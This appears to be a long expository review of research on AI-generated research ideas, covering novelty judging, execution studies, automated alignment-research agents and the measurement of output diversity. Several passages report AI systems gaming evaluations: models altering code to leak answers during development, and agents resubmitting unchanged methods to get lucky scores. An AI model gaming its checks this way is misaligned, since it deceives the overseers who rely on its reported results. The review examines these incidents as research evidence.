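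On a smaller set of 36 disguised proposals, the plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar found none of the sources. Real cases are probably harder, because each proposal in this test deliberately copied a single paper. The test contained only copies, so it can't measure how often a check would reject an original idea. Newer models with better search tools may do better.

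These results make the 2024 novelty scores harder to interpret. Reviewers in that study spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, and in 80 of the 298 reviews they linked to existing papers to argue that a method wasn't new. They still missed the paper behind the uncertainty proposal. The score of 5.64 therefore reflects how new the ideas seemed to reviewers after about half an hour. Reviewers may also have missed existing papers that matched some of the experts' own ideas.

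### Where model judges and experts disagree

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested novelty judgments on research questions alone, which are easier to compare than full proposals because they don't commit to a method. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions from 746 computer science papers. They used models to identify which earlier papers had most influenced each paper, what gaps its authors saw in them and what question they set out to answer. People checked 50 of the questions against the papers and approved them all.

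Six models each wrote five new questions from the same earlier papers. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3. On originality, GPT-5.5's best question averaged 2.79, compared with 2.03 for the questions from the papers.

On *non-obviousness*, both judges scored GPT-5.5's best question above the paper's question in 27.2% of cases when they saw each question separately. When they saw the questions side by side, this rose to 49.1%, mostly because there were fewer ties.

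Two experts then compared the questions in 50 cases without knowing where each came from:

| Rater | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts and the judges plainly lean in opposite directions. The evidence on individual questions is much weaker. The two experts agreed on 60% of the cases, but raters with these overall preferences would agree on about 49% even if they ignored what the questions said:

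(0.14 × 0.38) + (0.78 × 0.56) + (0.08 × 0.06) ≈ 0.49

The second expert preferred the papers' questions by 28 to 19, which could also be chance. Even if it is, the disagreement with the judges remains, since an expert with no preference would still differ sharply from Gemini's 41 to 4.

Each side had an unfair advantage in the comparison. GPT-5.5 had five attempts at each question, while the papers had one. The papers' questions benefited from hindsight, because they came from well-cited papers on projects that had already worked. The experts might also have recognised some of those questions. Self-preference can't easily explain Gemini's verdicts, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had worded the papers' questions.

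#### Narrow questions

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions were framed as research gaps but stayed too close to the papers the model had read. For example, if one of those papers measured the effect of padding on medical questions, a narrow follow-up question would be whether the effect changes when the padding comes at the end. A broader question would be which properties of an answer, other than its content, affect its grade.

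Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to measure a question's narrowness by how similar its wording was to earlier work. This failed because the papers' own questions were more similar to that work than the generated ones were. Asking a judge directly worked better. On a scale where 3 means closely tied to one source, Gemini gave GPT-5.5's questions an average of 1.35 and the papers' questions 0.47. A high novelty score doesn't rule out narrowness, so a team that uses a judge should probably ask about it separately.

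### Plans that nobody has tried

Even an expert who knows the whole literature would have trouble judging whether a proposal is worth doing, because experiments usually change an idea before publication. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, collected 26 pairs, each containing an idea as researchers had carried it out and an untested rewrite of it. In ten pairs, a judge that read only the final text rated the untested rewrite higher. Giving the judge access to the literature did not prevent this.

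A rewritten research plan may look better than the original because it can promise a cleaner method and a bigger effect without meeting the problems that forced the researchers to compromise. The sample is small, but anyone who ranks plans by reading them faces the same difficulty. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas from experts and a model, and the experts' ideas overtook the model's on many measures.

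### What newer systems change

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a stated problem and a challenge that current solutions don't meet, rather than from a broad topic. A *gap finder* reads related work in the same field and identifies a limitation that existing methods share. An *innovator* looks for mechanisms that overcame a similar challenge in other fields. A *report writer* turns the result into a proposal, which must include predictions and the results that would refute them.

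For the padding problem, the gap finder might identify that existing corrections subtract points for length, which also penalises answers that are long because they contain more. The innovator might draw on a similar problem in economics, where a new car can cost more because of inflation or because it is a better car, so economists estimate how much each feature adds to the price. The report writer could then propose estimating how much each correct point adds to a grade and treating any remaining effect of length as bias.

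#### Rewarding agreement with real papers

Liu and colleagues trained the three agents separately on 14,500 machine learning papers from 2026. A model had split each paper into the problem, the challenge, the gap, the central idea and the full proposal, so every agent's output had something to match. The reward is:

reward = 0.85 × g × (quality + match + citations) / 3 + 0.15 × rules

Here g is 1 if the output passes basic checks and 0 if it fails. *Quality* is a judge's rating of the output on its own, *match* is the output's agreement with the real paper, and *citations* is the overlap between the output's references and the paper's. *Rules* penalises errors such as an invalid format.

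Two of the three terms in the brackets reward the agent for doing what the human researchers did. This should keep proposals realistic, but it seems likely to discourage directions that no one has thought of.

#### Novel compared with what?

For testing, Liu and colleagues used 277 other papers from 2026 and hid everything published that year from the systems. A judge then scored each proposal's novelty against all the literature, the literature before 2026 and the literature in the same field. The overall score is the average of novelty and quality. Here are two of the three novelty scores with the quality and overall scores:

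| System | Novelty against all literature | Novelty against the same field | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaScientist, trained | 67.3 | 70.9 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.3 | 17.0 | 85.5 | 68.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 19.9 | 84.4 | 69.5 |

The trained IdeaScientist's overall win is impressive because it runs on Qwen3.6-27B, which is much smaller than the other systems' models in this table, but the win comes entirely from the same-field score. Without that score, IdeaScientist would get about 74, Claude Code 77 and Codex 78. A system that looks for mechanisms in other fields will naturally produce proposals that are hard to derive from its own field, which is useful only if the mechanism transfers.

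The novelty scores are also hard to reconcile. Liu and colleagues define novelty as the difficulty of deriving a proposal's central mechanism from a set of papers. The whole literature includes the field's papers, so a mechanism that is easy to derive from the field should also be easy to derive from the whole literature. Yet Claude Code scored 17.0 against the field and 68.3 against the whole literature. Perhaps the judge saw only a selection of papers that left out the closest ones, or applied a stricter standard within the field. The 68.3 is therefore poor evidence that the ideas are absent from the literature.

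In blind comparisons based on 50 papers, two annotators preferred the trained IdeaScientist to most rivals running on the same model. Its leads over DeepScientist and its own untrained version were not statistically significant, so the system's division of labour may matter more than the training. Two experts' ratings of a separate set of 50 proposals had a correlation of 0.56, another sign that judging proposals is subjective.

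#### Searching for ideas that researchers would miss

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, try to measure how surprising an idea would be to a whole field. They reduce 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring building blocks, such as training methods and ways of evaluating a model, and score every combination of three. *Coherence* is how closely a combination resembles those in real papers. *Unavailability* is how far it is from anything that a group of existing researchers has worked on. With both measures on the same scale, the ranking is:

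score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

A higher β favours stranger combinations. Artiles and colleagues set it to 0.7, and a language model turns the highest-scoring combinations into proposals.

To test the scores, they rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025 and counted how many of its top 10,000 combinations appeared in 2025 papers. There were 762 matches with β at 0 and 453 with β at 0.4, compared with about 21 expected by chance. The 453 included 40 combinations whose parts had never appeared together before, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

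With β at 0.6, the list included only 31. The test is therefore good evidence for the coherence score but weak evidence for settings near the one used to generate the proposals. Even an excellent direction is unlikely to appear within a year if few researchers could propose it, so a longer wait might give a fairer result. Two of the researchers founded a company that sells research-discovery tools, which is another reason for an independent test.

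### What laboratories leave to people

In September 2026, OpenAI said that people there still choose the research priorities and the ideas and results worth following up. People also decide when a system should be scaled up, paused or deployed. Both this account and the company's figures on delegated work are self-reported. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that agents in its research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

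OpenAI also says it has built an automated "research intern", which completes well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Liu and colleagues, citing OpenAI's account, note that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the agents' output. The agents mostly work on directions that someone has already chosen.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, which includes deciding which experiments to run and which ideas to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one of the company's possible future scenarios, in which AI development becomes largely automated while people still set the research direction.

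Ranking proposals before testing them could matter less if agents run the experiments. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers each ran more experiments in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. If an agent can run a small test of a proposal in a day, trying ten proposals may be better than asking reviewers to pick the best, especially when the reviewers barely agree. Proposals that need large training runs are too expensive to test this way, so somebody still has to choose among them in advance.

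OpenAI's statement is about who makes the decisions, so it could hold even if models write many of the proposals. A researcher who picks one of ten directions generated by a model sets the priority, but only from among those ten.

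## What happens when generated research ideas are carried out

In the 2024 blind study, reviewers preferred a model's proposals to experts' proposals before anyone had run the experiments. Si and colleagues then paid 43 researchers to carry out a sample of those ideas, and had reviewers rate the finished projects. Ratings of the model's ideas fell by one to two points out of ten on every scale, much more than ratings of the experts' ideas. The *ideation-execution gap* is the fall in an idea's ratings between its proposal and its completed experiment.

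### The 2025 execution study

Each researcher named their preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning who had written it. Experts had written 19 ideas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the other 24. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, for $20 an hour and a $600 bonus. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews.

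Researchers spent an average of 112.6 hours carrying out an expert's idea and 93.7 hours carrying out one of the model's. The paper's summary says that each researcher spent over 100 hours, but this is true only of the average across both groups.

| Scale (1–10) | Experts' ideas, before and after | Change | Model's ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
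| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four scales, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.025 after correction for multiple tests. A sample of 43 is enough to detect this difference because each idea's first rating serves as its baseline, which removes much of the variation between good and bad ideas.

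The study shows that the model's ideas lost their lead after execution, but its sample is too small to show that the experts' ideas turned out better. The experts' finished projects scored higher on every scale, though none of the differences is significant when each idea gets one average score (p-values from 0.18 to 0.59). Three of the four differences become significant if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately. But reviews of the same project are all based on the same results, so the analysis by idea is safer. Si and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the two groups would differ after execution, and they acknowledge that they lack the statistical power to confirm it. Neither group did well, since the review form defines an overall score of 4 as a rejection.

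The first ratings also barely predicted the second. The correlation between an idea's expected effectiveness and its effectiveness in the finished project was 0.17 for the model's ideas and 0.02 for the experts'. With 24 ideas, the 95% interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so reviewers may have some ability to spot ideas that will work, but the study found no clear evidence of this.

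All the ideas were for prompting methods, and the model dates from 2024. The gap could be smaller or larger with a newer model or with ideas that involve training.

### What the researchers changed

Si and colleagues reviewed every change that the researchers made to their assigned idea.

| Type of change | Experts' ideas (19) | Model's ideas (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 11 | 18 |
| Metrics | 5 | 13 |
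| Human evaluation replaced by automatic evaluation | 0 | 6 |
| Models tested | 10 | 12 |
| Settings such as temperature | 7 | 7 |
| Baselines | 6 | 4 |
| Analysis | 4 | 7 |
| Wording of prompts | 13 | 7 |
| Average per idea | 2.9 | 3.1 |

Some of the model's plans were impossible as written. One named a dataset that did not exist, and another needed social information about speakers that its two datasets did not contain. One person found an idea so vague that they had to invent the method, and Si and colleagues excluded that project.

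The six replaced human evaluations are the most revealing changes. One of the model's ideas was to have language models play roles from different cultures, with native speakers and cultural experts rating the results. Reviewers of the proposal said the use of native speakers could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced the human raters with a judge model to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. The model had received credit for a study that was unrealistic within its three-month limit. But these replacements can't explain the overall gap, because the model's average scores fall slightly more when the six ideas are excluded (2.01 points instead of 1.98 on the overall scale).

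### Why the ratings fell

Reviewers often gave the model's proposals credit for benefits that hadn't been tested. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Once the experiments had been run, almost every review took the results into account. In one case, a multi-stage method for making replies more empathetic did little better than simply asking the model for empathy.

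Reviewers also noticed faults in the experiments that they had overlooked in the plans, including weak or missing baselines, metrics that differed from those in earlier work, and high computing costs. Some of these faults were visible in the proposals, but readers are more likely to ask which baselines a method should beat once they can see its results.

Stricter standards for finished papers probably explain part of the fall. The overall score for the experts' ideas fell by 0.63 even though their other three scores hardly moved. If stricter standards lowered the overall score for the model's ideas by the same amount, they account for about a third of its 1.98-point fall. They may have lowered it more, since the model's proposals contained more untested promises that could lose credit.

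The experts' ideas may also have received more help. The researchers spent about 20% longer on them and more often had to write the prompts themselves, which gave them a chance to improve a vague idea. I doubt this explains much of the gap, because reviewers gave both groups of projects almost the same scores for code quality and for how closely they followed the original idea.

In ordinary research, people would have changed the methods too. Li and Chen traced eight projects from their first idea to the final one, and in each, a particular result or paper prompted the decisive change. In one, an early experiment on turning tables into text showed that a few examples were enough to teach a model to copy words but not to write fluently. The researchers kept the copying mechanism and replaced the rest with a pre-trained language model. The execution study's rules prohibited such revisions,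 so it measured how good the ideas were as first drafts.

### Searching with measured results

*Execution-grounded search* puts the revision back, and automates it. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that works in rounds:

1. A model reads the code for a standard training method and proposes 50 or 80 ways to improve it.
2. For each idea, a model writes ten versions of the code change. If a version doesn't fit the existing code, the model sees the error and has up to two chances to fix it. The system keeps the first version that fits.
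3. The system runs the new code on GPUs for a fixed time.
4. Evaluation code that the model may not alter measures the result. This precaution was necessary because, during development, models had several times changed the code in a way that leaked the text they were supposed to predict.
5. The model sees earlier ideas with their results and proposes the next batch. At first, half of the new ideas combine the strengths of ideas that beat the standard method, and half have to be completely different from earlier ones. The share of combinations grows in later rounds.

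Si and colleagues tried this on two tasks, with three models from 2025:

| Task | Standard method | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to solve mathematics problems | 48.0% correct | 69.4% correct | 68.8% correct |
| Train a small language model to a set quality | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics comes from the best student in a Stanford course, and the search's 0.6-point lead over it means little. The search result is the best of hundreds of ideas scored on the same validation set, so luck probably contributed to it, but luck can't plausibly explain the 21-point gain over the standard method. On the second task, specialists who compete on a public leaderboard were still more than nine times faster.

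The feedback itself seems to help. When GPT-5 proposed the same number of ideas without seeing any results, its best idea was worse from the second round on. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

A good idea can get a bad result, because the result also depends on which model writes the code. On the mathematics task, 84% of Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. Nobody has checked whether the winning ideas still work on larger models or other datasets.

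#### Why training on the results narrowed the ideas

The search changes the model's prompt but not its weights. Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B to propose ideas. The reward was each idea's measured result, or 0 if the idea failed to run.

The average idea improved. On the mathematics task, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting failures as 0. But the best idea in each round did not improve, and the ideas became much more alike. On the language-model task, two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end. One replaced a standard component with a close relative, and the other averaged saved copies of the model from different points in training.

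The size of the rewards makes this unsurprising. On the language-model task, the reward is 1 divided by the model's error (its *loss*). The standard method has a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307. The best idea from the earlier search had a loss of 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. A brilliant idea therefore gains 0.011 and a failed one loses 0.307. An idea as good as the best one would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to earn a higher average reward than a safe idea that merely matches the standard method:

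0.307 / 0.318 ≈ 0.965

More complex ideas probably fail more often. Si and colleagues found that the ideas with the longest reasoning were the least likely to run, and that the model's reasoning became shorter during training. They briefly tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear gains before they stopped. A reward that gave more credit for exceptional results might still help.

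### When agents beat researchers

Two studies from the summer of 2026 have seemingly conflicting results on whether agents can do research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that agents beat experienced researchers at correcting faults in language models. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (July 2026) reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents given the questions behind two unpublished papers produced work that the original authors rejected. Both studies mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict.

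Chen and colleagues chose ten *alignment failures*, which are ways a model can behave against its developers' intentions, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method and spend about 30 minutes training a small open model with it. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

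share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The final score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent can't succeed by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others. If a method closes 60% of the gap on one benchmark, 40% on another and none on the third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is 0.

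The best methods for all ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the Petri conversations and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Their side effects are less certain. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed Chen and colleagues' check for lost ability because it could only detect falls of more than about 11 to 13 points.

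#### How fair was the contest?

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The researchers had one attempt and never saw a result. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 methods for each failure, compared with roughly four human ideas. If every method were equally likely to be the best, the agents would have the best method for a given failure about 97% of the time (150 / 154.3) and for all seven about 82% of the time. The agents' success on all seven is therefore weak evidence that a single idea from an agent is better than a single idea from a researcher.

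The scoring was also strict for first attempts. A human idea that improved results on two benchmarks but slightly worsened them on a third scored zero, with no chance to revise it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost ability.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods in quantities that people can't. That is still useful, especially at about $4 an hour per agent. In another experiment, starting 30 runs from the researchers' ideas gave about the same results as letting the agents choose where to start, so the first idea may not matter much when each attempt takes half an hour.

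### When agents had no score to improve

Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent one research question, $3,000 for model use and six days, including a one-day extension. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a table of data has changed too much for a model to handle reliably. The goal was a paper good enough for a leading conference.

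The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the original authors'. They tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

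A null result from a small test is a poor reason to abandon an idea. Suppose a method really raises accuracy from 50% to 55%. A test with 50 questions answered with the method and 50 without it has only about a 7% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. For an 80% chance, the test needs about 1,600 questions in each group.

The agents' own model reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later considered fatal. But it listed the serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by making smaller claims and adding caveats. They didn't collect better data or return to the ideas they had dropped.

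#### What a clear score changes

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a named fault in a small model | Answer the question behind an unpublished paper |
| Feedback | A score for every method | Written reviews from models |
| Attempts | About 150 methods per fault | One paper per question |
| Test of success | Benchmarks and automated audits | The original authors' judgment |

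In the alignment study, people had already decided what to measure, which data to use and what counted as an improvement. An agent with poor judgment could still make progress there, because bad methods got low scores and trying again took little effort. In the other study, the agents had to make those decisions themselves, and most of the experts' criticism was about those decisions. The question about tables could also have been scored if someone had first chosen the datasets and the methods to beat.

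In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of systems that automate research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) also find that the successes easiest to verify pair a model with an automatic check, such as a program that tests each proposed algorithm. Without such a check, readers often can't verify the claims. Of 24 systems in the survey, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

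The score probably explains only part of the difference, because the two studies also set different standards. Nobody asked conference reviewers to judge the alignment agents' best methods, and a method can improve a benchmark without being new or interesting enough to publish. The experts who rejected the two papers were co-authors of the study, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an agent had written the papers. Two papers are also a very small sample, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it tried one of the questions. A fairer comparison would give one group of agents an open question and another group the same question with datasets and a score already chosen, then have blind reviewers judge both sets of papers.

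Agents can try to game a clear score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

This problem is more serious in open-ended work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* argues that automated safety research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The two rejected papers were bad enough that experts could tell, but those experts had spent months on the same questions. A more polished paper on a question nobody had studied would be much harder to judge.

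### Cheaper substitutes for running every idea

Testing 43 ideas in the execution study took more than 4,000 hours of work, so a team with hundreds of proposals would want to know which ones to try first.

#### Predicting the result

A model could learn from past experiments to predict the results of new ideas and rank them before anyone runs them. The 2025 execution study and Chen and colleagues both recommend this as future work and cite an earlier paper on it by Wen and colleagues. Neither study tested such a predictor on its own ideas, so neither shows that one could have identified the ideas that did best.

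A predictor trained on published papers would have few examples of the failures it has to predict, because researchers tend to publish methods that worked. Records from execution-grounded search should be better training data, since they include the failures. Si and colleagues have published theirs, which cover about 3,900 ideas from three models. A team could train a predictor on one of the two tasks and check whether its top choices on the other do better than randomly chosen ideas.

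#### Running a smaller experiment

The results of a small experiment may not hold at full size. Chen and colleagues have the best evidence that they can, since their selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, but that increase is modest compared with the gap between a small open model and a frontier model. They also suggest studying which quick measurements predict the results of long experiments, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

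Using a smaller model is a better way to save money on an experiment than cutting test questions, because the team can keep enough questions to detect an improvement. With only 50 questions, a team would discard most of the ideas that offer modest gains.

#### Improving only some of the proposals

Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, tested a way to use fewer tokens before any experiment is run. A small model wrote 16 rough ideas on each of ten topics. The system then picked four per topic that were promising and different from one another, and had the model develop them into proposals with a method, data, baselines and a plan. Across the ten topics, this produced an average of 23.7 distinct proposals that a judge rated as strong. Developing five per topic, without choosing for variety, produced 21.8 and used about 10% more tokens. Picking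 four at random produced 22.2, so most of the reduction in tokens came from developing fewer ideas.

The same 3-billion-parameter model wrote, developed and judged the proposals. Judges from other model families checked 72 of them and agreed that the developed proposals were better than the rough ones, but disagreed about which way of choosing proposals was best.

Nobody has carried out any of these proposals. The judge gave credit for details such as a named dataset and a complete list of baselines, which a model can add without making the idea more likely to work. In the execution study, the model's proposals also had detailed plans, and their ratings still fell. A useful first test would be to take 20 of Zhang's rough ideas, develop ten chosen at random, and run small experiments on all 20.

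## Repetition and narrow range in generated material

In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. The share of new ideas fell with each batch, until the number of distinct ideas almost stopped growing. A raw count of generated ideas or test items can therefore badly overstate the amount of distinct material.

Even a large amount of generated material can be repetitive or narrow in three ways. The first is *near-duplicates*, where one model writes the same thing again with new details. A set of 200 questions about medical trials might contain 30 that differ only in the drug and the two event rates. The second is *missing regions*, where the items all differ but leave out part of the topic, such as trials that stopped early. The third is *convergence*, where different models, or different people using them, produce the same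 output.

Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others. If a set has no questions about trials that stopped early, deleting near-duplicates won't add one, and neither will a second generator that also omits the subject.

### How similar are the answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much each model repeats itself and how similar different models' answers are. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto. The study covers more than 70 models and gives detailed results for 25.

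They compared the answers using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Some were identical, such as the motto that two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote for a self-help page.

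Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this range is a reference point for the scale, not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a length and tone, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. Using the original study's data, they compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but using unrelated requests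 as the comparison makes the repetition look much greater than it is.

The reanalysis also corrects the original study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers, when 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 answers from the original project and found that 90.2% used a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest were scattered over many rarer metaphors. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this concentration is not typical.

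Neither study shows that models are less varied than people, who also often compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Why the range narrows

One likely cause is training that rewards typical answers. Developers commonly train models on human judgments of which reply is better, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour familiar text when making these judgments. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find a reply more helpful if a *base model*, which has not had this kind of training, gave it a higher probability.

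A small preference for typical text can have a large effect. Let α be the weight of that preference in the reward and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. If several answers are equally good, ideal training gives each a probability proportional to:

(probability under the base model)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model proposes three equally good ideas 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With γ = 3, the trained model proposes them about 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. It can still produce the rarer ideas, but a team would need more attempts to see them.

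The formula shows how a preference for typical text could narrow a model's output, but not how much of the observed narrowing that preference causes. Training doesn't always narrow output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's output can be more varied than the data it should imitate, depending on the model and dataset.

Shared prompts also cause repetition. If every request contains the same description and examples, the outputs differ only by chance. Adding information doesn't help much if every request gets the same information. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write research proposals, and gave some of them a list of the most common tasks and methods in their field. For proposals on machine learning systems by Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, the diversity score was 33.1 with the list and 34.9 without it.

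Filters can then narrow the set further. Suppose two kinds of idea are equally common and equally good, but a judge scores the familiar kind half a standard deviation higher on average. If the team keeps the top 10%, about 71% of the surviving ideas will be familiar ones. A second round of filtering would remove still more of the unfamiliar ideas.

Jiang and colleagues found some evidence that judges have preferences of this sort. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and the judges' scores agreed less with the average human ratings among answers that people rated as similar in quality. But some of that drop is unavoidable, because those ratings vary too little for a judge's scores to track them closely. The result also doesn't show that the judges preferred familiar answers in particular.

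### What repetition does to a score

A test with many similar items gives a less precise score than its size suggests. For example, Bloom's diversity setting can produce 50 conversations from ten base scenarios with five variants each.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. For n items in groups of m, with a correlation of r between results in the same group, it is:

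effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The denominator is the factor by which similarity within groups increases the variance of the average. Each item counts once for itself and r for each of the m − 1 others in its group. With r = 0.5, the 50 conversations carry the information of about 17:

50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 16.7

Writing more variants soon stops helping. With 100 variants of each scenario, the team would have 1,000 conversations but an effective sample size of only 19.8, and no number of variants could raise it above 20 (10 / 0.5). Adding ten new base scenarios with five variants each would raise the effective sample size from 17 to 33, with only 50 more conversations.

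#### Error bars by group

The team doesn't need to know r to calculate an honest error bar. It can average the results within each group and see how much the group averages vary. Suppose that the behaviour appears in this many of the five conversations for each scenario:

5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0

The total is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Treating all 50 conversations as independent gives a standard error of 6.9 percentage points:

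√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069

The ten group averages are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and so on, with a standard deviation of 0.389. Calculated by group, the standard error is 12.3 points:

0.389 / √10 ≈ 0.123

The first method gives a 95% interval of about 26% to 54%. The second, which allows for the small number of groups, gives 12% to 68%. If another model scored 60% on a similar test, the first interval would suggest a real difference, but under the second the difference could easily be due to chance.

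Grouping works only if the team puts related items in the same group. If three of the ten base scenarios are versions of one story, the error bar will still be too narrow. Grouping also can't correct for parts of the topic that the items don't cover.

### How rewording fools the measures

A generator could turn the drug-trial question into one about a fertiliser that cuts crop failures from 8% to 6% of fields. The new question has different vocabulary and a different subject, but tests the same calculation. Each of the usual measures of diversity could count it as new:

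| Measure | What it reports | Why the fertiliser question may count as new |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate rate | Share of items that are too similar to an earlier one | The new vocabulary takes it below the similarity cutoff |
| Embedding distance | How far apart the texts are on average | Farming and medicine have distant embeddings |
| Entropy-based score | How many equally common kinds of item would give the same variety | A program that sorts items by wording puts it in a new group |
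| Topic coverage | Share of a list of topics that has at least one item | It fills the empty "agriculture" slot |

The entropy-based score needs a formula. If pᵢ is the share of items in group i, the effective number of groups is:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

For three groups of equal size, the formula gives 3. If one group has 80% of the items and the other two have 10% each, it gives 1.9. The *Vendi score*, which Artiles and colleagues use for research ideas, applies the same formula to the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between items. It doesn't require sorting the items into groups, but it is only as good as the similarities in the table.

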